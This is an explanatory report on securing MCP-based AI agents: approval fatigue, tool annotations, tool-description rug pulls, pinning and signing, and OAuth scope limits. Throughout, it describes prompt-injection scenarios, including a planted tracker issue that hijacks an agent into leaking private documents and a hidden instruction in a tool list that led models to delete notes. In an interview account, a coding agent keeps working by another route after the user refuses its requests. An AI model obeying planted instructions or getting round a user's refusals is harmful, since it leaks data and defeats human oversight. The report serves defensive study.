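Users seem to confirm fewer calls one by one as they gain experience. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder, reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval. After about 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

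That strategy suits mistakes that develop slowly and that the user can reverse. It does little against a single call that sends out a document, because the call may finish before the user notices it. Users also interrupt for other reasons. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive.

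*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents harming files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. (Some reports fall into both groups.) For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may do things the user didn't mean to approve. Since the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

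### When users write the rules themselves

People who tire of answering the same question could answer it once, in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions involving e-mail, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the participant's assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions to help with a budget. No attacker was involved, and every prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount.

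Yan compared three ways of handling permission. The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, and participants decided only on those it had not allowed. The third group wrote four permission rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or require the agent to ask.

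| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The 53.9% is weak evidence of how well a model can block overreach, because the model in this study could not block actions. It sent ten actions to the participants, including all seven that were overreach, and the participants approved those seven 46% of the time. If the model had blocked all ten, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the 11 actions that the tasks needed. As in the first group, people decided whether to allow each overreaching action, but they answered eight fewer questions. Being asked less often did not make them noticeably stricter, though 18 prompts may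 be too few to cause fatigue.

User-written rules did worst, mainly because most of them neither allowed nor forbade anything. Of the 140 rules, 114 (81%) told the agent to ask, 16 forbade a category and ten allowed one. The third group's 245 overreach actions (seven for each of 35 people) had the following outcomes.

- Rules that forbade a category blocked 31.
- Rules that allowed a category let 15 run.
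- Rules that said "ask" sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 and denied 66.

Participants who had written rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to confirm every action. Selection may explain part of this gap, because people who forbade a category never saw the prompts they would have refused. But 60% of all 245 actions still went ahead when those settled by rules are included. Yan's data can't show why, though people who had written rules may have felt that they had already made the important decisions.

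Participants were reluctant to forbid anything partly because the categories were coarse. A rule against spending money would have stopped the airport ride that the participant needed. Forbidding the agent to read private information would have blocked only overreach, but participants could not know this when they wrote the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose to be asked. Before the simulated day, participants had also said what they would want in similar cases. When an "ask" rule later brought up an overreach action that they had said the agent should never take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling did not show how much overreach they stopped.

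The comparison is weaker because Yan didn't assign everyone to the groups at random. After an initial random assignment, Yan recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules, so just 16 of its 35 members were randomly assigned. Without the later recruits, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25 percentage points below approval of every action and 19 below automated review, so the extra recruitment doesn't seem to have created them.

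The second weakness is that Yan tested several differences at once, which makes it more likely that one will look real by chance. After a strict Holm correction, which allows for this by requiring stronger evidence, the gap between user-written rules and approval of every action remained statistically reliable (p = 0.009), but the gap between those rules and automated review did not (p = 0.068). The study therefore supports the claim that the rules protected people less than asking every time. It does not show whether they did worse than automated review, or how well more precise rules would work, such as rules that name a recipient or set a spending limit.

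### Why people caught 14% in one study and 60% in the other

Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach when they confirmed every action. The group with more technical experience did worse, so a lack of software knowledge can't explain the gap. The tasks differed much more than the participants did.

Yan's participants only had to decide on the agent's actions, a job their instructions compared to supervising a new assistant, whereas prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers during a coding task. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants soon had reason to expect it. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Yan's prompts also stated the consequence of an action, such as a $12 charge for travel insurance, while Anthropic's testers had to work it out from the command.

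The two studies also counted different things as failures. Almost no one wants an agent to run a clearly dangerous command, but some users may welcome an action outside the task. In the group that confirmed everything, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce their trip publicly. Many of those who allowed the call probably read the request and wanted the agent to make it. Excluding the call raises the group's blocking rate from about 60% to 68%. Some of the other approvals may also reflect real preferences, so Yan's figures understate how well people noticed what they were approving.

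Neither percentage is a general rate at which people catch bad calls. Yan's conditions are closer to those of a personal assistant that asks a few plain questions a day, while Anthropic's are closer to those of a coding agent, or any host that interrupts its user's work with dozens of technical prompts. The employee with 41 routine calls to confirm is in a situation like Anthropic's.

Closer attention would not catch every harmful call. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes faulty with no visible sign. Participants who missed the silent faults were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. The experiment tested how people review finished work, not how they approve single calls, but a tool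 call that is harmful only because of its context poses the same difficulty.

### How developers describe their own habits

Surveys can ask about people's ordinary work, which these experiments could only imitate, but they record only what people say they do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, and about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share who read requests carefully is probably lower, since Yan's participants departed from their own earlier answers.

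People said they look more closely at riskier requests. About 77% did so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% for requests they hadn't expected. More than half would never give an agent access to sensitive data (62%), to e-mail or other personal information (59%), or to administrator rights (56%). Almost everyone was more comfortable with read-only access. That preference makes sense for avoiding accidents such as a deleted file, but less so for preventing data theft, which may start with a read-only call.

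Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was highest (36%) for access to the internet, external APIs and connected tools, the type closest to an MCP call, and lowest (21%) for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

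Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey took place at a single time and heavy users may differ in other ways, so it doesn't show that warnings make people careless. But it gives little reason to expect that training people about incidents will make them read prompts.

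Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar action without close review can be reasonable, so 64% is not an error rate. They also kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing the rest, including 251 that people had completed suspiciously fast.

Developers seem to put more effort into planning and reviewing an agent's work than into watching it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. These users set limits and planned the task with the agent beforehand, then reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent work. One reason may be that they gave agents small tasks, which left little to watch. Reviewing the result can work well for code, because a developer can read the changes and reject them before anyone uses them, but it can't undo a sent message or a disclosed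 file. Only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey logged or audited agents' actions, so most had no such record to review.

Even a deliberate refusal may achieve less than the user intends. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued its work by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that route stayed within the limits. Declining a call blocks only that call, even if the user meant to rule out the whole approach. Approvals are just as easy to misread. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval, which a host might treat as a lasting preference, may show only that the user was tired or short of time.

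### Fewer and better questions

Most experienced users don't want to abandon oversight. Of the 21 surveyed in *Hedwig* (Shukla and colleagues, 2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and another two wanted questions only when something risky or unexpected happened. In Wu's larger survey, 65% wanted to be asked before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% when their instructions were ambiguous.

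Several companies have moved in this direction, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person, who may change the details of a call or add information before it runs. Microsoft has argued that agents should send only uncertain or higher-impact actions to a human reviewer. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its experiment, because an engineer who sets out to check one important change is in a different position from a tester clicking through prompts.

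For the employee's summary, a host could ask once for approval of a plan to read the open issues and write one private document, then ask again only if the agent tried to do something else. That would replace 41 questions with one, so a second question, about a public reply outside the plan, would be much easier to notice. This works only if the host can recognise which calls to ask about, and in MCP much of the information about what a tool does comes from the server that offers it.

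## Can a client rely on what a server says about its tools?

A host can skip most confirmation prompts if it can tell which calls are risky. MCP servers can supply part of that information through tool annotations, which the client receives with the tool's name and description before any call. Four annotations, in the protocol since March 2025, describe how a tool behaves. Each is a yes-or-no value that the specification treats as a hint.

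| Annotation | Meaning of "true" | Value if the server omits it | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false | Whether to skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | true | Whether to warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | false | Whether to retry after a failure |
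| openWorldHint | The tool deals with things outside its own system | true | Whether to check the result for untrusted text |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. If a server omits all four annotations, the client should assume that the tool can make destructive changes, that repeating a call may repeat its effect, and that the tool interacts with external systems. The Model Context Protocol maintainers made annotations optional to keep servers easy to write.

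### Sorting the four tools

Honest annotations for the company's four tools would look like this.

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public tracker | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Post a reply on the tracker | No | No | No | Yes |
| Read private documents | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| Write a private document | No | Yes, if it can overwrite | Yes, if it replaces the whole text | No |

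None of the four hints covers private data, so the tool that reads private documents gets the most reassuring values. The open-world hint also has the same value for reading the tracker, which brings in strangers' text, and for posting replies, which can send company text out. A host therefore can't tell from these values whether a session contains the whole lethal trifecta.

The reply tool counts as non-destructive because it only adds something, even though the company can't take back a secret that people have read. A host that warned only about destructive tools would post the stolen text without asking. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter rule, which they found in the source code of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex asks before using any tool unless it is declared non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. For the employee's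 summary, it would fetch all 40 issues without asking, then ask once, about writing the document. If a planted issue then led the agent to post a reply, it would ask about that too. The rule works well here, provided that both servers describe their tools correctly.

The hints also give little information about whether an action can be undone. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is over budget, and the agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. No annotation would have shown the host which booking it could reverse. Similarly, the idempotent hint can mark a payment as safe to repeat, but the client can't use it to find out whether a payment that timed out went through.

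### What is a hint worth if nobody can trust it?

When the maintainers reviewed the original proposal for tool annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought annotations would be valuable if clients could believe them, but asked what a client could do with a hint that might be false. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The maintainers compromised by calling all annotations hints. Under the current specification, clients MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

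The cautious defaults strengthen Hosmer's argument. Any value that differs from its default makes a tool look safer, so a dishonest author would falsify those values. A client that follows the defaults already treats an unknown server's tools as unsafe, so it loses no protection by ignoring that server's hints. This is less convenient, because the client has to ask for confirmation even when a tool is harmless. A warning from an unknown server helps only a client that ignores the defaults and would otherwise have run the tool without confirmation.

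Hints are more useful when the client has independent reasons to trust the server, for example when a company runs its own servers behind a login. But the maintainers report that most clients treat any installed server as trusted. In these clients, a user who installs a server to try it out also accepts everything it declares about its tools.

The maintainers distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces one. They say that an annotation that is useful only if it is true should instead be a contract, enforced in the authorisation layer, the transport or the environment where the tool runs. To be certain that the document server can't send files to outsiders, the company should restrict that server's network access rather than rely on a closed-world hint. The maintainers still think a program that applies a company's rules can use imperfect hints, as long as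 it checks the hints against other signals.

A tool's description can be wrong even when its author is honest. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with the code behind them and found mismatches in 9.93%. Its program, DCIChecker, gathers the code that each tool can reach and asks a language model whether the description matches it. The program then asks the opposite question, because the model tends to agree with whatever a question implies, and adds a third step if the answers conflict. Most of the mismatches were about what the tool does, and many descriptions overstated what the code could do. Overstatement wastes the agent's time but is less dangerous than an undisclosed effect, which the paper illustrates with a weather tool that also saves the user's queries and sends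 them to an analytics service. The study did not cover annotations, but an author who forgets to update a description may well forget to update the annotations too.

### What servers declare and what hosts do with it

Many servers declare nothing. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the tool lists of every reachable remote server in the official MCP registry, which contained 98,291 tools. Of these, 74.0% had at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in all four hints for each. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%. The destructive hint was present on 65.8% of tools, mostly on read-only ones, where it has no meaning. Only 3.1% of all tools were marked as potentially destructive.

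Local servers are no better at annotating their tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examines 400 servers drawn at random from those that users install through npm, a public library of software packages. Of the 195 that started, 194 offered tools. Of these, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, which left 58.8% of the tools without annotations. In an earlier hand-picked sample, 41.5% of the tools had no annotations, so studies of popular servers are likely to overstate how common annotations are.

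The maintainers describe confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations, but Yao and colleagues found little sign of this in practice. They traced how 41 popular open-source hosts and frameworks handle an ordinary MCP call under default settings. Seven prompt the user, one uses an automatic reviewer, and 32 have no approval step. Only Codex CLI generally uses the annotations to decide whether a call needs approval, although VS Code, which normally prompts, skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. Marking a tool as destructive changed nothing except in Codex CLI and the host with the automatic reviewer.

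The researchers also tested a tool that could delete notes and whose only safeguard was an annotation marking it as destructive. They connected it to agents built on four frameworks. The list that the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete a second note. Of the five inexpensive models tested, some never tried to obey and others tried every time. All 180 attempted deletions went through.

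Some server authors skip their own checks because they expect the host to ask the user. A server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips them "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to its documentation. That assumption is wrong for most of the hosts in the study.

Yao and colleagues then calculated what would happen if hosts applied the defaults. They paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications in their study, leaving out the frameworks. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing enforces human approval today. If every host prompted unless a tool was declared read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. But hosts would also prompt for many more harmless tools. Among tools that the researchers' search program had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, because few of these tools carry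 the hint that would exempt them.

The 5.4% is also optimistic because it covers only tools that the search program flagged. Including the ones it missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts and frameworks. The calculation counts whether a prompt appears but not whether anyone reads it, which is a large omission given approval fatigue. The proposed rule would also let the company's agent post the stolen text, because the reply tool is correctly declared non-destructive. The researchers mention a stricter option, exempting only read-only tools from prompts, which would close that gap but add still more prompts.

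### Proposals for better annotations

One reason for needless prompts is that an annotation describes the whole tool, while the risk often depends on the arguments. *SEP-1862*, a formal proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub to change MCP (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), gives the example of a tool called `manage_files` that can both read and delete. Its server has to declare it destructive, so a client asks for confirmation even when the agent is only reading. Under the proposal, the client would first send a `tools/resolve` request with the tool's name and the intended arguments, and the server would reply with a definition for that operation. For a read, the definition would be marked read-only.

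This would make prompts more accurate, but the reply would still be a hint, and a dishonest server could report that a call only reads a file and then delete the file. Morrow also notes that a client that wasn't going to prompt anyway could skip the request, so an agent that runs everything automatically would benefit only if its rules or its automatic reviewer used the reply. Another participant, who liked the idea, asked what a client should do if the reply changes the list of accepted arguments after the model has chosen its arguments.

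Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI also proposed SEP-1913, which adds annotations for trust and sensitivity. Its main change would let a server label each result, not only the tool. Labels could mark a result as sensitive, private, drawn from the open world or possibly malicious, and record where it came from. If a search returned both public and private items, the server could label them separately. Clients would attach the labels to later requests.

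With these labels, the tracker server could mark every issue as outside text, and the document server could mark its files as private. When the model then tried to post a reply, the host could detect that the session contained both kinds of text. A stranger who files an issue controls its text but not the server's label, so an honest server's label would still be accurate even if the text were hostile. A malicious server could omit the label. The labels also don't block anything by themselves, so the host would have to enforce them as data moves.

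The GitHub user kapil8811, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, describes an experimental Python version of SEP-1913. Its vocabulary includes categories for health, financial and personal data and for credentials, along with fields for where data comes from, where it goes and how severe an outcome could be.

MCP results can already carry other labels, which show whether content is meant for the user or the model, how important it is and when it last changed, but not whether an outsider wrote it. The Model Context Protocol roadmap, updated on November 16, 2026, reports that most implementers haven't adopted these labels and suggests dropping them if they aren't useful. SEP-1913 could also go largely unadopted and be considered for removal, since it too depends on thousands of server authors doing extra work.

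Neither proposal has become part of the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists both as drafts, along with SEP-1984, a broader set of annotations. The group that the charter set up can only make recommendations. The Model Context Protocol index of proposals, with entries up to October 2026, lists none of the three as accepted or final. The maintainers have moved the next release from December 2026 to March 30, 2027. An older proposal needs the backing of a working group or the core maintainers, and a place in the review queue, before its next formal review. Behavioural hints aren't among the roadmap's priorities, and proposals outside those priorities wait longer and must meet a higher standard. The roadmap allows for unlisted additions, but either proposal would have to be final by mid-January to be included in the March release.

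### When a tool changes after approval

Even an accurate description can change later. Suppose the employee reads the tracker server's tool descriptions, finds them harmless and approves the server. A month later, the server's operator adds an instruction to the descriptions for the model to fetch private documents. Security researchers call this a rug pull. The approval still applies, even though the employee has never seen the new text.

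The specification allows a server's tool list to change. A server that has declared support for change notices SHOULD send one to subscribed clients, but a malicious operator has an incentive not to. A client can also cache the list for a period that the server sets, five minutes in the specification's example, so it may learn of a change late. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes how hosts restart their clients to pick up new tool names and descriptions. The new text then reaches the model even if no person has read it.

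Estimates of how often this happens vary with what researchers count. In PromptArmor's study, 37% of connectors for ChatGPT and Claude changed within six weeks. Afsar cites a study by Bharti in which descriptions changed for 8.6% of 19,099 registry servers over 89 days. Bharti tracked the descriptions in the registry, which can stay the same while the tools behind them change, so PromptArmor's figure is probably the better guide for users of popular connectors.

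#### Pinning the approved text

A client can protect itself by pinning, which means saving the definition that the user approved and comparing it with what the server sends later. *We built the security layer MCP always needed*, from the security company Trail of Bits, presents the company's program mcp-context-protector, which sits between the host and a server. When the user first connects a server, the program blocks everything, including the descriptions the server would send to the model. The user reads the server's instructions and its tool and parameter descriptions in a separate window, and the program stores the approved version. If a tool is new or its description or parameters have changed, the program hides that tool until the user approves it. If the server's general instructions change, the program blocks the whole server.

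Pinning proves that the model is reading the same tool description the user approved, which matters because a poisoned description can take effect before the agent calls any tool. But the description may already have been harmful when the user approved it. The program can help with that first review by running a prompt-injection detector and showing control characters that could hide text on the screen, but the user still has to judge the description.

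Withholding changed tools until someone approves them works with any host or server, without their cooperation. An unattended agent may then be unable to finish its job, but that is safer than letting it run with text nobody has read. The drawback is frequent review. Trail of Bits expects users to tire of approving changes and recommends that organisations whose servers change often have security engineers review the changes centrally. These engineers would also know what to look for.

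A related proposal, SEP-1766, would require every server to publish a digest of each tool, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the underlying data does. MCP Hangar, a project that builds software for managing MCP servers, had already implemented the core of the proposal, which was still open in May 2026, according to its *ADR-004* (2026). Published digests would make it easier to refer to an exact version of a tool, but the client would still need to do its own comparison, because a dishonest operator can publish any digest.

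#### Signing it

Pinning doesn't verify that the server a user first approved was the real one. *ETDI* (2025), short for Extended Tool Definition Interface, addresses this with signed and versioned tool definitions. A provider signs the definition with a secret key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. The design adds OAuth, a widely used system for granting access, so that an identity provider can confirm the signer's identity and the definition can list the permissions the tool needs.

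A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this exact text. It does not show that the tool is safe or the description accurate. A vendor can sign a harmful update, and so can anyone who steals the vendor's key. Signing the mismatched tools that Shi and colleagues found would not fix the mismatch. ETDI also requires much more work than pinning, since host and server developers would have to change their software and manage keys. Trail of Bits nevertheless considers it a potentially robust solution if developers adopt it widely.

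#### Checking servers in a registry

A registry could examine servers before listing them so that users don't each have to, but a listing in the official registry currently proves very little. When Afsar tried to start the 400 randomly chosen servers, once each and without credentials, 150 failed to start and another 53 needed credentials. Commercial registries may do more, but Trail of Bits points out that they have no standard process for reviewing code and no agreed list of attacks to look for.

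Shi and colleagues want registries to check that descriptions match code before accepting a server. But automated checks make many mistakes. Afsar cites research in which fewer than half of the sampled alerts from existing MCP scanners held up when people examined them. SCAN-MCP's reports held up much better, but people still had to test them to establish that. The official registry was growing by about 195 servers a day in the summer of 2026. Each check is also valid only for the version the registry examined.

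The company's tracker server could go wrong in several ways, and the three methods cover different ones.

| Event | Pinned definition | Signed definition | Registry check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's update adds a poisoned instruction | Blocks the tool until someone reviews it | Accepts it if the vendor signed it | May catch it if the registry checks every update |
| An impostor offers a server under a similar name | Accepts it once the user has approved it | Rejects it if the client knows whose signature to expect | May catch it if the registry verifies publishers |
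| Someone alters the definition on its way to the client | Blocks it, except on first use | Rejects it | Can't see it |
| The code changes but the definition doesn't | Accepts it | Accepts it | May catch it in a package, but not on a remote server |

The last event is the hardest to detect. If a server comes as a package, a reviewer can read its code and the company can keep using the version that passed. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, where neither the registry nor the client can inspect it, and the operator can replace the code at any time. This is becoming more relevant, as the share of servers in the official registry that were available only remotely rose from 42.6% in July 2026 to 49.7% in August. A company that uses a remote server can still limit which data and accounts it can reach.

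## How far can access rights limit an unattended agent?

Limits on what a connection can reach still hold when a tool description is false or an attacker's text has misled the model. MCP sets these limits through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to their account on another service without sharing the password.

The program that wants access receives an access token, a string that it sends with each request. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "read documents", and the server should refuse anything outside them. A separate program, the authorization server, signs the user in and issues the token. It may belong to the MCP server's operator or be a separate service, such as the company's own login service. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the employee's first connection to the document server goes as follows.

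1. The client sends the document server a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to a file that names the authorization server it trusts.
2. The client opens the employee's browser at that authorization server, stating who it is, which scopes it wants and which MCP server they are for.
3. The employee signs in and agrees. The browser carries a one-time code back to the client.
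4. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the document server checks it each time.

The employee decides once, in step 3, and the later checks need no human attention. This suits an unattended agent, but the consent can become outdated. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, points out that the agent may act hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured. A client may also receive a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens when old ones expire. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, connects refresh tokens to agents that keep working long after the user was last involved.

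Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that accepts requests from anyone can still conform to the specification. Its authorization rules also cover only servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's computer takes its credentials from the settings there, and those credentials may carry far more rights than the task needs.

### The attack behind each rule

MCP's first release, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to check who was calling. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the March 2025 revision adopted OAuth and required clients to use PKCE, which protects against stolen authorization codes. The client invents a secret, sends only a hash of it when requesting the code, and reveals the secret when exchanging the code for an access token. A thief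 who intercepts the code can't redeem it without the secret.

The June 2025 revision of MCP made the server a protected resource, which checks tokens and publishes the address of the authorization server it trusts. The client therefore doesn't have to guess where to send the user to log in, and an attacker has less chance to supply a fake login page.

The same revision bound each token to one server. The client has to name the MCP server when it requests a token, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other server. According to the Model Context Protocol list of changes, the purpose is to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Without this rule, if the tracker server and the document server both trust the company's login service, a malicious tracker server could present the employee's token to the document server and read private files. The protection works only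 if the authorization server supports the binding and the document server checks it.

Another rule from June 2025 forbids an MCP server from passing the client's token to another service. If the document server keeps its files with a storage company, it must obtain a separate token for that company's service, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). If servers could forward tokens, an attacker who compromised any service in the chain could reuse the employee's token elsewhere.

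In November 2025, the maintainers added step-up authorization, which lets a client request more scopes during a task. The client starts with few scopes. When it attempts something they don't cover, the server rejects the request and specifies the missing scope, and the client requests a token with that scope from the authorization server. A stolen token carries fewer rights because the client hasn't collected every permission in advance.

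Step-up has two weaknesses. First, if a server doesn't specify the scopes it needs on first contact, the client should request every scope in the server's published list, which is narrow only if the operator has kept it so. Second, under the July 2026 rules, a client that needs a new scope requests it together with all the earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. The token's permissions can therefore grow throughout a long task, and the procedure has no step for removing a scope.

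The November 2025 revision also changed how a client identifies itself to an authorization server it hasn't used before. Under the older method, dynamic client registration, the client registers itself and supplies the return address for the authorization code. If the server accepts any address, an attacker can register one, persuade a user to approve the request and receive the code. Under the newer method, described in Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the client's identifier is a web address where its developer publishes the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches this document and must reject any return address that isn't listed.

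An attacker can still publish a document on their own domain, so somebody has to decide whether to trust the domain. The document also doesn't prevent one program on the user's computer from impersonating another that uses a local return address. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers deprecated dynamic registration but kept it for older authorization servers.

The July 2026 revision also addressed the mix-up attack. A client may use several authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to make the client send it an authorization code issued by an honest server. The client must now record which server it chose and compare that record with any issuer named in the response before sending the code anywhere. Authorization servers SHOULD include the issuer in their responses, but they don't have to. If a server omits it and hasn't announced that it will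 include it, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect a future revision to require servers to include the issuer.

### How many servers apply the rules

Zhou and colleagues searched for remote MCP servers with two search engines that index machines on the internet, then contacted each candidate. Of the 7,973 live servers they found, 3,233 (40.6%) let anyone use their tools, 2,312 (29.0%) relied on a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.5%) used OAuth. Most of the open servers they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, so the 40.6% figure overstates the danger to real data. But one was a company's internal customer database, put online by mistake without a login, and it exposed more than 5,000 records.

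The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. In 114 servers, anyone could register a client with any return address. In 81, the authorization server accepted requests with PKCE missing or weakened, and 72 did not properly show users where the authorization code would go.

This sample probably overrepresents weaker servers. The researchers tested only servers that offered dynamic registration, and they had to exclude 316 protected by strict company access controls. The study also predates the July 2026 revision. None of the study's nine types of flaw concerns whether an MCP server checks a token's scopes or intended recipient, so the results don't show how many servers enforce the limits that would contain a hijacked agent.

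*Exposed by Design* (2026) found even less use of OAuth: 380 of the 414 internet-facing servers it audited (91.8%) lacked it. The difference may come from sampling, since an audit that tests a server's tools can reach open servers more easily than those behind a login. In a larger pool of 640 servers, the same audit found 687 tools whose names and descriptions indicated that they ran operating-system commands, all available without a login. Token scopes don't protect such servers, because an attacker can call the tools directly, without a token or an agent.

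### A narrow token and a broad one

Suppose the company's two servers follow all the rules and offer one scope for each of their four tools. The employee's summary needs two scopes, one for reading issues and one for writing documents. An agent with narrow tokens holds only those two, while an agent with broad tokens holds all four. The attacker then takes control of the model through the planted issue.

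| What the hijacked agent tries | With broad tokens | With narrow tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read a private document | The server allows it | The server refuses |
| Post a reply on the tracker | The server allows it | The server refuses |
| Overwrite the release plan | The server allows it | The server allows it |
| Put a false statement in the summary | The server allows it | The server allows it |

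Either refusal would prevent the theft of a private document. The release plan remains exposed because the write scope covers every document the employee can change. A scope for a single folder would protect it, but only if the server's developers had created one. No scope could keep the false statement out of the summary, because the agent has to be able to write the summary.

A refusal can also start the step-up procedure, in which the client requests the missing scope. An employee who approves the request out of habit turns the narrow token into a broad one. A request for the reply scope during a task that involves no replies is a useful warning, so the host of an unattended agent would do better to stop there than to wait for approval.

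Narrow tokens offer much less protection when the task is broad. If the employee asks the agent to answer each issue with help from the company's documents, the agent has to read issues, read documents and post replies, which together make up the lethal trifecta. An attacker can then plant an issue that makes the agent post a secret. The call passes every check because the token is genuine and current, the authorization server issued it for this MCP server, and its scopes cover the call. These checks establish that the employee allowed the client to post replies, but not that the employee wanted this one. Dissanayaka similarly notes that a valid OAuth grant doesn't show whether the agent should have wanted to take an action.

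Short token lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a copied token, but they don't stop a hijacked agent, because it acts through its own client, which can renew the token as usual.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope permits a type of operation, such as sending a payment, but usually doesn't restrict the recipient or amount. The server therefore can't distinguish the action the user wanted from any other that the scope permits. The paper proposes PAUTH, a system that authorises only the operations and arguments that the user's task implies. In tests that included AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated agent tasks and attacks, PAUTH allowed every harmless task and blocked every attacking call. This is strong evidence that PAUTH stops the attacks tested, but it doesn't guarantee that PAUTH would stop others. PAUTH also has to infer which operations an ordinary-language request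 implies, which is harder if the request is vague.

### Finding the smallest sufficient set of scopes

Even choosing ordinary scopes is difficult, because they overlap and their names can be misleading. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can run under more than one branch of the permission structure. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice with a program that sits between the agent and the services it uses.

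MiniScope first takes from each service's documentation which scopes permit which operations. If one scope permits everything that another does and more, the program ranks it as broader. The agent then submits a plan listing the operations it intends to carry out, and MiniScope solves this problem:

Minimise Σ cost(*s*) · *x*(*s*), so that at least one chosen scope permits each operation in the plan.

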